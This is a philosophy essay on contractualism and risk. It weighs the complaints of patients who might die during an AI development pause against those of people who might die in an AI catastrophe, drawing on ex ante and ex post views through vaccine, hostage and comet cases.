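# Contractualist complaints against AI risk and against AI pauses

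## Two policies and the people who could object to them

Contractualism is the moral view that people should act only in ways they could justify to everyone affected. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the best known, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Philosophers have applied the view to promises, rescues, vaccines and public risks. It also bears on a current dispute over whether AI companies should keep building more capable systems as fast as they can or governments should make them wait.

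A patient could die during a pause in AI development, of a disease that AI-aided research would have cured in time. If development went ahead instead, someone else could die in a catastrophe that an AI system causes. A society can't both pause and go ahead during the same years, so these deaths belong to different futures, but each person could object that they would have lived under the other policy.

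"Proceeding" means developing and deploying advanced AI without an enforced delay. A "pause" is an enforced delay of any length, by any enforcer, in developing or deploying the most capable systems (actual proposals differ on both). An "AI catastrophe" is an event in which advanced AI kills all or most people alive. Proceeding may not lead to a catastrophe, a pause may not prevent one, and nobody knows which cures AI would bring or when. So when the choice is made, dying in a catastrophe and dying because a pause delayed a cure are both only possibilities. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what actually happens to them (ex post).

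Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Considering only how things go for people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, notes that this conclusion rests partly on the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. That is about 62 million deaths a year, though AI could prevent only some unknown share of them.

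Bostrom's models weigh possible gains against possible losses. A contractualist instead asks whether the people who lose out under a policy have a stronger objection than anyone on the other side. Scanlon built his theory around cases such as promising and rescue, so applying it to the timing of AI extends his reasoning beyond what he claimed.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon starts from the principle that would permit an act, meaning a general rule about what counts as sufficient reason for acting in a given way. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) gives three reasons for not looking only at the act. Harms too small to notice can add up for one person when many people cause them. A sacrifice that is small when made once can take over a person's life if a principle requires it every week. People also want assurance that others will leave certain parts of their lives alone, which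 no single act can give them.

A case Scanlon takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference this makes. Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If only that transfer mattered, White would have the greater loss, and Grey would have to give up the organ. But under a general rule requiring such gifts, White could keep the organ only until someone else would gain more from it, and the same would be true of everyone's organs. Scanlon concludes that White lacks sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets Grey refuse, though he grants that others may disagree.

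One possible principle for AI would permit developers to deploy a technology that could cure fatal diseases even though it might kill most people alive. A competing principle would permit a government to hold that technology back to make the catastrophe less likely, even though some patients would die waiting. Almost everyone now alive has two stakes in the choice, because they might fall ill and a catastrophe might kill them. Scanlon similarly points out that each person is a possible organ donor and a possible recipient, so a rule about organs has benefits and drawbacks for everyone.

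The contractualist counts only personal objections to these principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, each person must object on her own behalf, not for a group. The patient can cite her own death but cannot add the deaths of everyone else on the ward. The catastrophe victim also cannot cite the end of human civilisation as bad in itself, because Scanlon bars appeals to the impersonal value of outcomes. This is a large omission for anyone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because of the future it would cut off.

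But personal objections can concern more than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person burdened under either principle loses the same amount of well-being, but she has a further objection to the racial one because those who follow it fail to respect her status as a person. So the patient and the catastrophe victim may each object both to dying and to how they came to die.

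The objections must also be generic. Martin describes generic reasons as those that people in a certain situation plausibly have because of their position. Anyone with a fatal disease has reason to want a cure sooner, and this counts against a pause even if one patient would vote for it because she fears for her grandchildren. Similarly, one man's willingness to take his chances with AI does not weaken the objection open to anyone whom a catastrophe would kill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, so it does not depend on whether anyone actually protests.

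In an early version of the view, published in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Scanlon already treats reasonable rejection as comparative. Whether a person can reject a principle depends on how her loss compares with the losses of others, under that principle and under the alternatives to it. The force of her objection depends on how badly off she would be in absolute terms and on how much better she would fare if people followed a different principle. If AI would not have cured a patient's disease in time even without a pause, the pause does not deprive her of a cure, so she has no complaint of this kind against it.

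Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, states the natural way to turn this into a rule. The person with the largest complaint has the most reason to reject a principle, and her rejection is reasonable only if her complaint is larger than those that others have against an alternative. In symbols, let *c*(*i*, *P*) be the weight of person *i*'s complaint against policy *P*. The strongest complaint against *P* is

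*C*(*P*) = max *c*(*i*, *P*), taken over every person *i*.

Policy *P* is rejected if and only if some available alternative *Q* has *C*(*Q*) < *C*(*P*). If proceeding and pausing are the only options, the one with the larger *C* is rejected, and if the two values are equal, neither is.

The notation makes the rule look more mechanical than it is. Scanlon denies that the strength of a reason always depends only on hours of pain or years of life. The strength of someone's reason to want relief may depend, for instance, on how badly off she will be without it. Somebody has to judge whether one person's reason is sufficient given another's, and sometimes the answer will be unclear.

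### Death versus Headaches

A case from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) shows how much this differs from adding up welfare. A rescuer can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann's death weighs as much as a million headaches. A utilitarian, who favours whatever act produces the most total well-being, saves Ann if there are fewer than a million headache sufferers and lets her die if there are more. A contractualist saves her however many there are, because her complaint against being left to die has a weight of a million, while the strongest complaint against saving her has a weight of one, even if a billion people share it.

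Rüger remarks that many people find the contractualist answer obviously right. But Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that the judgments most people already make about tiny risks of dying commit them to the opposite answer, whether or not they think only consequences matter.

In the choice about AI, the patient and the catastrophe victim both die, so there is no million-to-one gap like the one that makes Ann's case easy. If one of their complaints outweighs the other, it must be because of some other difference, such as the chance of each death, the years each person loses, or how the policy causes each death.

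### Why a complaint is not a veto

Neither death is enough to show that the policy behind it is wrong, because we must also compare the burdens that the alternatives would place on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a principle places a burden on me, but every alternative places a greater burden on someone else. If I am reasonable, I withdraw my objection when I see that the other person's is more pressing. I still bear the burden, but it is no longer a ground for rejecting the principle.

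If every complaint were a veto, the patient could block a pause and the catastrophe victim could block proceeding, so neither policy would be permissible. The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives individuals something close to a veto, since he holds that a rule is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule at all. Scanlon objects that this lets a single person who doesn't care about the needy, or who thinks they deserve no help, defeat a duty to help them. He wants each person's reasons weighed against everyone else's, so that nobody can block a principle merely by being indifferent to what others stand to lose.

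Scanlon imagines telling the person who loses that the justification takes her reasons for objecting as seriously as anyone else's. That may be little comfort to someone who is about to die, but it differs from telling her that a larger total benefit justified her death.

### The case for going person by person, and the case against

Contractualists refuse to add up complaints because each person has one life, and a gain in somebody else's life does not make up for a loss in hers. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Steuwer traces complaint-based theories to the charge that utilitarians ignore it and treat all benefits and burdens as if they fell on a single entity. Sen and Williams make this charge in their introduction to the 1982 collection, arguing that once a utilitarian has recorded how much utility a person contains, that person matters no more as an individual than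 a single petrol tank matters in a study of national petrol consumption.

Scanlon thinks an apparently fair procedure proposed by the economist John Harsanyi has the same defect. Harsanyi proposed choosing principles as a self-interested person would if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and argued that she would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Scanlon replies, in his essay for Sen and Williams, that the highest average may come from giving many people slightly more while a few, whom he calls the Losers, do terribly. If nobody would do nearly as badly under another arrangement, the Losers seem to have a reasonable complaint, and telling them that the gamble was a good one does not answer it. Anyone who defends proceeding, or a pause, as the better bet for a randomly chosen person would have to answer the same objection.

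Others reject the approach mainly because it seems to leave numbers out. Under the simple rule, it makes no difference that a catastrophe would kill billions while a pause might kill far fewer people. Parfit showed that refusing to count small losses can even hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes his example of someone who claims it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose a community of a million people chooses the extra year a million times, each time for a different person. Everyone gains a year, which is 525,600 minutes, but gives up 999,999 minutes, so each person ends up about eleven months worse off than if the community had always chosen the minutes.

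In 2002, Scanlon said that the part of his book about adding up complaints had seemed to him the least satisfactory (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). He now calls it a mistake to have compared one person's reason with only the single strongest reason on the other side, because a principle is supposed to be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons. He still insists that anyone who rejects a principle must have a personal reason for rejecting it. The strongest-complaint rule is the simplest form of contractualism, but it is therefore no longer its founder's considered view.

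People who accept the rule still face a doubt that the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised about the duties of the rich toward the very poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thinks that in the present state of the world there may be no set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, since any principle of aid will either demand too much of the affluent or do too little for the destitute. The choice about AI could present the same problem, because each policy could lead to a death that the person who dies has good reason not to accept. Under which policy is the strongest complaint weaker, and does that make the policy justifiable to each person, including the one who dies under it?

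## Judging complaints before or after the outcome is known

A person's complaint against a policy is fairly easy to weigh when everyone knows what the policy will do to her, but in practice nobody does. Fried (2012) makes this point in a passage of *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that Rüger quotes. Even someone who aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger isn't certain to harm him, because the gun might misfire or be unloaded. So contractualists need a way to decide how much weight to give a complaint about a chance of harm.

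Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects at the time of the choice, multiplying each harm she might suffer by her chance of suffering it. Ex post contractualists judge it by how strong an objection the worst-off person would have in the outcomes it may produce. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this choice as a dilemma. If contractualists count objections to actual outcomes, they will struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, but if they count only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James recommends the ex ante version.

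### A million children and three vaccines

The standard test case comes from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is only capacity to produce one kind.

- The *safe* vaccine saves every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- The *risky* vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of getting no protection and dying. One child's result has no bearing on another's.
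- The *selective* vaccine fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because of a known genetic trait.

About 1,000 children will die if the risky vaccine is used, and exactly 1,000 if the selective vaccine is used. Frick calls the children who die after getting the risky vaccine "luckless" and those the selective vaccine doesn't protect "doomed". Nobody can name the luckless children in advance, so they are statistical victims, while the doomed children are identified victims.

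Rüger illustrates the stakes by giving a life in full health a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. He uses these figures for a single child, but they can also be used to compare all the complaints, if a child's complaint against a vaccine is what she loses by not getting the alternative.

Choosing between the safe and selective vaccines involves no uncertainty, so the two approaches agree. Each child who would die under the selective vaccine loses 8 points under it, while each of the other children loses 2 under the safe one. Contractualists therefore choose the safe vaccine, even though 999,000 children will be unable to use a leg so that 1,000 can live.

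Ex ante and ex post judgments disagree about the safe and risky vaccines. Each child's expected well-being is 8 with the safe vaccine and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 with the risky one. Every child therefore has an ex ante complaint of 1.99 against the safe vaccine and none against the risky one. But the chance that the risky vaccine works for all million children is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than 1 in 10^434. At least one child will almost certainly die who would have lived with a paralysed leg if given the safe vaccine. Ex post, that child has a complaint of 8 against the risky vaccine, while nobody has a complaint of more than 2 against the safe one.

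| Choice | Ex ante | Ex post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe or selective | Safe | Safe |
| Safe or risky | Risky | Safe |
| Risky or selective | Risky | Probably indifferent |

The last row is Frick's main evidence against the ex post approach. The selective vaccine lowers a doomed child's prospects from 9.99 to 0, whereas the risky vaccine lowers each other child's by only 0.01. Ex post contractualists see a dead child either way, so in Frick's terms they miss the difference between "we know that someone will die" and "there is someone whom we know will die".

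### The argument from a single child

Frick also argues directly for choosing the risky vaccine over the safe one. Rüger explains the argument with a child called Ann, and it has four premises:

1. If Ann were the only child at risk, whoever chose for her should choose what is in her best interest, given what they know.
2. The risky vaccine is in her best interest, because its expected value for her is 9.99 and the safe vaccine's is 8.
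3. Every other child faces the same possible outcomes with the same chances.
4. Treating the other children too doesn't change Ann's prospects or set her interests against theirs, so the right choice for each child alone is also right for all of them together.

It follows that all million children should get the risky vaccine. Frick generalises this into the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option if it has higher expected utility for every person than any alternative. Whatever happens, whoever chose the risky vaccine can tell each child that the choice was in her best interest when it was made. They couldn't say this to any child if they had chosen the safe vaccine.

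The second premise doesn't require paralysis to be terrible, since the risky vaccine has the higher expected value as long as a life with one paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99. But the premise does assume that expected value measures a person's interest. *Contractualism and risk preferences* objects that ex ante contractualists ignore how much people's attitudes to risk differ, so some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk these views allow. A parent who would accept a paralysed leg for her child to avoid any chance of the child's death isn't obviously making a mistake.

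Frick argues against ex post contractualists with the case of another child, Clara, who is the only one to take the risky vaccine and dies. Suikkanen (2019) reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Frick thinks Clara has no complaint, since the gamble was a sensible one for her. Ex post contractualists must then say that a child who dies after taking the same gamble alongside a million others does have a complaint, because someone was bound to die. Frick finds this asymmetry odd. He also thinks it relies on the adding up that contractualists reject, because it combines the misfortunes of different children in different possible outcomes.

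Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve offer a serious reply to the first premise, arguing that people should decide as they would with full information. Steuwer illustrates this with a guardian deciding whether to take a gamble on behalf of many children. The guardian knows that one child will lose out, though not which one, and that with full information she wouldn't choose the gamble for that child. The gamble is in every child's interest only because she is missing some facts. Steuwer thinks the reply works in some cases and fails in others, depending on whether those facts exist yet.

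The single-child argument seems to have helped persuade Scanlon, the theory's founder. He originally took the ex post side, partly because of a rule that would force a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects, because most people would benefit from the research and few would become subjects, yet it seems plainly wrong. By 2013 Scanlon had endorsed the ex ante view, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

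Frick applies what he calls the decomposition test to the medical rule. When a policy has several stages, people must be able to justify what they do at each stage to everyone it affects at that time. The lottery that picks the subjects might pass this test. But when the experimenters start work on a subject who has lost the lottery, they can't justify the experiment to her, because she no longer has just a small chance of harm to weigh against a large expected benefit.

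### Victims whose names nobody knows

Rüger thinks contractualists should reject the single-child argument, though he accepts that it is seductive. He imagines a variation on the selective vaccine case in which doctors have tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 with the trait that makes the vaccine useless, but after a computer failure nobody can match the results to names. Each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of being doomed. The selective vaccine therefore gives every child the same prospects as the risky one, so an ex ante contractualist must allow it, despite having forbidden it when the names were known.

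To show why this is implausible, Rüger imagines two such vaccines, each of which will fail a different group of 1,000 children. There is no reason to prefer either, so the doctors pick one at random. Before they use it, they recover the records and learn which children it will fail. Rüger thinks they clearly shouldn't switch to the other vaccine, since that would favour one group of children over another for no good reason. But if learning the children's names is no reason to abandon the vaccine, it is hard to see how knowing them could make a permissible vaccine forbidden.

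His second case, the Glass Box Villain, makes the drawback clearer. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and twenty-five of extra-heavy glass. He makes a bystander choose between one shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and one shot at each of the heavy boxes. The heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, permanently disfiguring the occupants and leaving them at 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander refuses to choose, all twenty-six die.

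Suppose the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box. Zeta stands to lose 10 points of well-being and each of the others half a point, so every contractualist would save Zeta. If instead the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is in which box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Her expected well-being is 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The first option is better for every hostage in expectation, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the bystander should let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

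The result depends on how many hostages there are. Rüger keeps the number at twenty-six, but on his figures the two options are equally good for everyone when there are twenty heavy boxes, and killing becomes better when there are more than twenty. In each version, the person in the ordinary box would die and nobody else would suffer more than a disfigurement. Contractualists normally deny that many small harms can outweigh a death, but here the number of small harms determines whether someone dies.

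An ex ante contractualist could reply that each hostage doesn't really have a 1 in 26 chance, because someone is already in the ordinary box and shooting at it is not in that person's interest. Rüger answers that Frick can't use this reply, since after the computer failure there is also already a fact about which children are doomed. Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks giving the vaccine without testing would be justifiable to each child.

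Alternatively, Frick could accept the result. He calls his approach "counting the numbers without aggregating" because the number of people affects each person's own prospects, but he never adds one person's complaint to another's. Rüger admits that his objection partly assumes its conclusion, that contractualists should find it troubling to let the hostage die. Someone who isn't troubled by that has no inconsistency to fix. But many people are drawn to contractualism mainly because it protects individuals from being outweighed by a large number of minor interests, and it would be strange if painting the boxes removed that protection.

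Another defence is that identified people have a special claim to help. Frick supports this with a case in which the money needed to rescue a trapped miner could instead cut each of 100 other miners' risk of dying in a future accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Prevention would save two lives on average, but the trapped miner faces near-certain death and each of the others only a small extra risk. Frick would rescue the trapped miner because his complaint is the strongest.

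Rüger replies that the trapped miner's complaint prevails because it is larger ex ante, whereas all the hostages in the opaque boxes have equal ex ante complaints, so the mining case gives no independent reason to treat a named victim differently from an unnamed one. He also denies that ex post contractualists must let the miner die. They don't know that two others will die if he is rescued, and they can take into account that the chance of at least two extra deaths is about 60 percent.

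Frick himself thinks his view goes too far when there are many more miners. With 1,000 others at risk, a rescue leads to about twenty more deaths on average, yet each person's extra risk is still only two percentage points. He concludes that we must sometimes decide what to do on grounds outside contractualism, such as the much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could also use such grounds to avoid their own awkward cases. These grounds wouldn't help Frick with the villain anyway, because total well-being is also higher if the hostage in the ordinary box dies.

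### From a dust cloud to forty million guns

If names don't matter, contractualists need some other way to describe the complaint of a person who will die. Steuwer works one out using a series of cases from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). In each case, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has two ways to prevent millions of deaths. One will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose his leg, and the other will put forty million Californians at risk.

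In *Dust*, the government can save Bob's leg by releasing a dust cloud over California. The dust will kill exactly one person, who has a rare genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is. On the available evidence, each Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying. An ex ante contractualist who identifies people by name multiplies each Californian's complaint against death by that chance, which makes it tiny, and so would save Bob's leg and let the Californian die. Most people would let Bob lose his leg to save the Californian's life.

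Contractualists have good reason not to add up the forty million small complaints, even though doing so would give the intuitive answer. In a case of Scanlon's, a technician is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. It would be wrong to leave him there to avoid annoying millions of viewers. Otsuka points out that *Dust* is different because the small complaints correspond to one person's actual predicament. The Californian with the predisposition is certain to die, so there is no need to discount her complaint.

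In *Wheel*, a giant roulette wheel in the sky replaces the dust cloud and will drop a ball on exactly one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so before it spins there is no fact about who will die. Otsuka still thinks the government should sacrifice Bob's leg. But now we can describe the victim only as "whoever the ball hits", who might be any of forty million people.

In *Guns*, the government fires at the comet with a weapons system that also has a gun pointed at each Californian. Every gun has an independent, truly random one in forty million chance of going off. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there might be none or several. The chance that at least one person dies is

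1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

There is a 26 percent chance of at least two deaths and an 8 percent chance of at least three. How much should a complaint against death weigh when there may be nobody to make it?

The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau argues that a contractualist may count a victim's full complaint in advance only when it is certain that someone will suffer the harm. In her example, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. The only person who can remove it would catch pneumonia by doing so. If the mine stays, exactly one labourer will hit it and suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of being injured, so each ex ante complaint is a tenth as strong as the complaint against catching pneumonia, and an ex ante contractualist would let the mine stay. Reibetanz Moreau gives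 the injured labourer a complaint of full weight, since only his identity is unknown. In *Guns*, where harm is not guaranteed, she would discount complaints by the probability of harm.

Steuwer objects that the verdict shouldn't depend on whether harm is certain, because a trivial change can remove that certainty. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails, so someone is sure to be harmed. If there is also a remote chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody, harm is no longer guaranteed, and the verdict might reverse even though nothing important has changed. Strictly speaking, even Frick's risky vaccine doesn't guarantee a death.

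Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, loosens the requirement from certainty to foreseeability. He calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people has about a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and he treats this as equivalent to near certainty that someone will suffer it. But the two conditions differ in *Guns*, where each of forty million people has exactly a one in forty million chance of dying, yet there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies.

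Steuwer thinks that ex post contractualists should drop the threshold. They can rank people from worst off to best off in every possible outcome, and treat "the worst-off person" as a position that different people occupy in different outcomes. The weight of the complaint attached to that position is the harm multiplied by the chance that anyone suffers it, a method called ex post discounting. If *h* is the weight of a complaint against certain death, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of *h* in *Wheel* and 0.63*h* in *Guns*. The second worst-off has a complaint of 0.26*h* in *Guns*, and so on down the ranking. Losing a leg would have to be nearly two-thirds as bad as death for Bob's complaint to outweigh the strongest one in *Guns*, so the government should still sacrifice his leg.

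An awkward consequence of the method is that its verdict can depend on which level of government decides. Suppose a pollutant in California's groundwater will make every resident lose a little finger, and a chemical that neutralises it gives each person an independent one in forty million chance of dying. Across the state, the chance that someone dies is 63 percent, which is enough to rule out the chemical. But Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so if the county decides, the chance of a death there is only just over 1 percent, and the discounted complaint about dying might weigh less than a complaint about losing a finger. If every local authority were that small, each could justify using the chemical while the state government could not, even though every resident would face the same risk. Steuwer asks whom the state would be wronging.

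### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer's own proposal, objective ex ante contractualism, discounts complaints for real chance but not for ignorance. In *Dust*, the history of the world already settles which Californian has the predisposition. The description "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" picks out the same person in every outcome that the government's choice could lead to, and her chance of dying is 100 percent. In *Wheel* and *Guns*, no such description is available, because nothing has yet settled who will die. Each actual person has only a one in forty million chance of dying. So Steuwer protects the Californian in *Dust* but permits the government to spare Bob's leg in the other two cases, contrary to Otsuka's intuition.

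Steuwer defends the distinction by imagining the president explaining the choice to a victim. She might address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, or she might address the Californian with the predisposition. Steuwer thinks these justifications are equally good, because contractualists care about whether an act *could* be justified to someone, not about whether anyone knows who that person is. But if the president addresses whoever the roulette ball turns out to hit, she isn't yet speaking to any particular person. Bob Johnson could fairly ask for whose sake he is losing his leg. If the government spares the Californians, that question never has an answer, because the wheel never spins.

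Defenders of the ex ante view can use this to answer Rüger's cases, although Steuwer doesn't apply his view to them. The person in the ordinary glass box is already there, whether or not anyone can see her, and the 1,000 children in the lost records already have the trait, so on Steuwer's view all of them have complaints of full weight. The single-child argument still works, but only for gambles where nothing yet determines who will die. In those cases, even a guardian who knows every relevant fact would choose the gamble for each child.

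Steuwer draws on John Broome's work about fairness to explain why it matters so much whether a person who died was doomed or merely unlucky. Someone who loses a lottery has less to complain about if she really could have won than if the result was fixed against her from the start. He adds a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. In the story, only one in four crews at an Allied air base in the Pacific survived their missions. An alternative plan would have sent half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and kept the other half at home. It would have raised each pilot's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks that people recoil from the plan because it dooms half the pilots, and that it would be no better if nobody knew which planes lacked fuel.

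The story shows that his view can rule out a plan that kills fewer people on average and that a pilot who simply wants to get home has good reason to prefer. Steuwer's view also makes the choice between vaccines depend on the biological reason they fail. The victims are luckless if a vaccine fails because of a random mutation, but doomed if it fails because of a gene that nobody has tested for. Steuwer accepts that the same 0.1 percent failure rate could therefore be permissible in one case and wrong in the other.

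Steuwer argues that people can be merely unlucky even in a deterministic universe, so the distinction still holds. He thinks chance depends on the level at which people describe events. The exact positions and speeds of all the particles may settle how a coin will land, but nobody can choose to flip a coin with a force specified to five decimal places. They can only choose to flip it, and at that level the result is open. If he is right, car accidents still involve real chance, while a hidden allergy doesn't.

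### Counting the risk as a further burden

Suikkanen tries to keep what is attractive about each approach. He agrees with ex post contractualists that a victim can object to the full harm she suffers, but adds that people can also object, looking back, to having had to live under a risk. If someone plays Russian roulette on his neighbour and the gun doesn't fire, the neighbour can still complain about the risk. If it does fire, he can also complain of having been shot, and contractualists can add the two complaints together because they belong to one person.

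In Frick's case, a child who gets the safe vaccine can object to her paralysed leg and also to having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after getting the risky vaccine can object to her death and to having faced a 0.1 percent chance of it. The safe vaccine is the worse choice if

paralysis + risk of paralysis > death + risk of death,

where each term is the weight of an objection. This holds if the difference between the two risk objections is greater than the difference between the two harms.

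Suikkanen points out that for any view about such cases, some version of his theory supports it, depending on how heavily one weighs risk. He regards this as a strength, because ex ante contractualists can't then accuse him of getting the cases wrong. But it also means that no one can use the theory to decide what to do until they have settled that weight, and the weight needed here is large. On Rüger's scale, death is 8 points worse than paralysis, while the expected losses differ by only 1.99 (2 for the safe vaccine and 0.01 for the risky one). A risk would have to count for about four times its expected harm, on top of the harm itself, to make the risky vaccine the right choice. Letting a child object to her paralysis and then object again to its having been certain also seems to involve some double counting.

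The approach is more convincing about the miners. Suikkanen argues that the trapped miner can object both to his death and to being unable to rely on other people's assurance that they would help him. This makes his complaint stronger than the complaint of someone who dies in a later accident, so he should be rescued when 100 others are at risk. If a million others are at risk, a rule that always favoured rescue would lead to about 20,000 deaths in that case alone. People living under the rule could object to the serious risk it imposed on them throughout their lives, and Suikkanen thinks that this could outweigh the trapped miner's extra objection. Unlike Frick, he can reach this answer without going outside contractualism.

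### Flying, building and driving

The most common objection to ex post contractualism is that it would forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer uses the example of air travel, where a part occasionally falls off a plane and badly injures someone on the ground. To keep the conflict simple, he supposes that the people under the flight paths never fly. If planes keep flying for long enough, somebody will almost certainly be injured this way, and the injury will be worse than anything a passenger loses by staying at home. It seems to follow that nobody may fly. Similar reasoning applies to large construction projects and higher speed limits.

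Scanlon's early answer was that people need only take reasonable precautions. James doubts that an ex post contractualist can rely on this, because the burden of taking extra precautions is weighed against the victim's like any other, and it will rarely outweigh a premature death.

Suikkanen cites a better reply from the philosopher Sune Holm, who points out that activities such as aviation also save lives and prevent other serious burdens. A ban on flying would therefore have victims too, such as a patient whose donor organ couldn't reach her in time. If someone dies under either policy, the person hit by debris no longer has a stronger complaint than everyone harmed by the ban, so the ex post contractualist can permit flying. This answers the objection for many useful activities, but it helps less when the benefits are widespread and minor. Steuwer describes a vaccine that would spare all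 forty million Californians a two-month limp but would kill about ten of them. Most people would allow it, even though it may save nobody's life.

Cases like that cause trouble for everyone, because many people's preferences about them are circular. They would accept ten statistical deaths to prevent the limp but not to save Bob Johnson's leg, yet they would save Bob's leg before sparing everyone else the limp. Steuwer breaks the circle by allowing the ten deaths for Bob's sake when the victims are truly luckless. He argues that each Californian would have to call an ambulance for Bob even if there was a one in four million chance that it would skid and kill her. Like Frick, he thinks that a large enough number of deaths can justify departing from contractualism altogether.

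Ex ante contractualists can permit air travel, but Endörfer thinks they treat its victims callously. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who will never fly and who loses an arm to falling debris. Jeb's lifetime chance of such an injury was one in a million, and ten million people lived with the same risk, so injuries like his were foreseeable. It seems clear that Jeb should receive compensation for losing his arm. But Endörfer argues that if Jeb's complaint was only against a one in a million chance of losing it, an ex ante contractualist can justify only a correspondingly tiny payment. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante approach, would permit flying only if injured people had a claim to compensation. Endörfer agrees with this requirement but denies that the ex ante approach can explain it in cases like Jeb's.

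### When everyone shares the same fate

In Frick's and Otsuka's cases, some people die and others live. Steuwer adds a case called *Gas*, in which the government must choose between causing Bob to lose his leg and releasing a gas that will drift to California. The gas has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone there, and otherwise it harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is again one, but the risk is correlated.

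Ex post discounting now gives the same result as the ex ante approach. Whoever ends up worst off has a one in forty million chance of dying, because nobody dies unless everybody does. The strongest complaint against the gas is therefore one forty-millionth of a complaint against death, which is too weak to prevent saving Bob's leg. In *Wheel*, by contrast, the same expected loss of life produced a complaint of full weight. Steuwer thinks this difference is embarrassing for ex post contractualists, who usually want to treat equal expected losses equally because a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die with her. They could restore equality by adding up the forty million small complaints, but then it would be hard to justify not adding up the football fans' complaints too.

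In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) responds that contractualists should give up the demand to treat equal statistical losses equally. He compares two acts. One is shooting at a person with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, and the other is destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Each act kills one-sixth of a person on average. But the shooter certainly owes someone a justification, because there is a person in front of the gun, whereas the box may be empty. Contractualism holds that justifications are owed only to actual people, so Zameska argues that if one of the two must happen, it should be the destruction of the box.

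His argument gives ex post contractualists a reason to treat some equal expected losses differently. But it doesn't directly explain the difference between *Wheel* and *Gas*, since all forty million Californians certainly exist in both. Ex post contractualists who accept discounting still have to explain why a complaint should drop from the full weight of a death to almost nothing when a risk threatens everyone together, as an AI catastrophe would.

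## What a victim of an AI catastrophe could object to

An AI catastrophe would kill all or most people alive, so each person's chance of dying in one is close to the chance that it happens. Ex ante contractualists and those who favour ex post discounting therefore give roughly the same weight to a victim's complaint, as in Steuwer's *Gas* case.

But her complaint is against proceeding as compared with a pause, and a pause would leave some of the risk in place. A company might ignore it, or governments might lift it before anyone knows how to control the systems. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe if AI development proceeds and a 3 percent chance if it pauses. She can't hold the 3 percent against proceeding, just as a patient whom AI wouldn't have cured in time can't hold her death against a pause. Her complaint is

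*c* = (*p* − *q*) × *L*,

where *p* is her chance of dying in a catastrophe if development proceeds, *q* is her chance if it pauses, and *L* is what she would lose. In the example, only two percentage points count. The formula isn't Scanlon's, but it combines his comparison between alternatives with a discount for probability.

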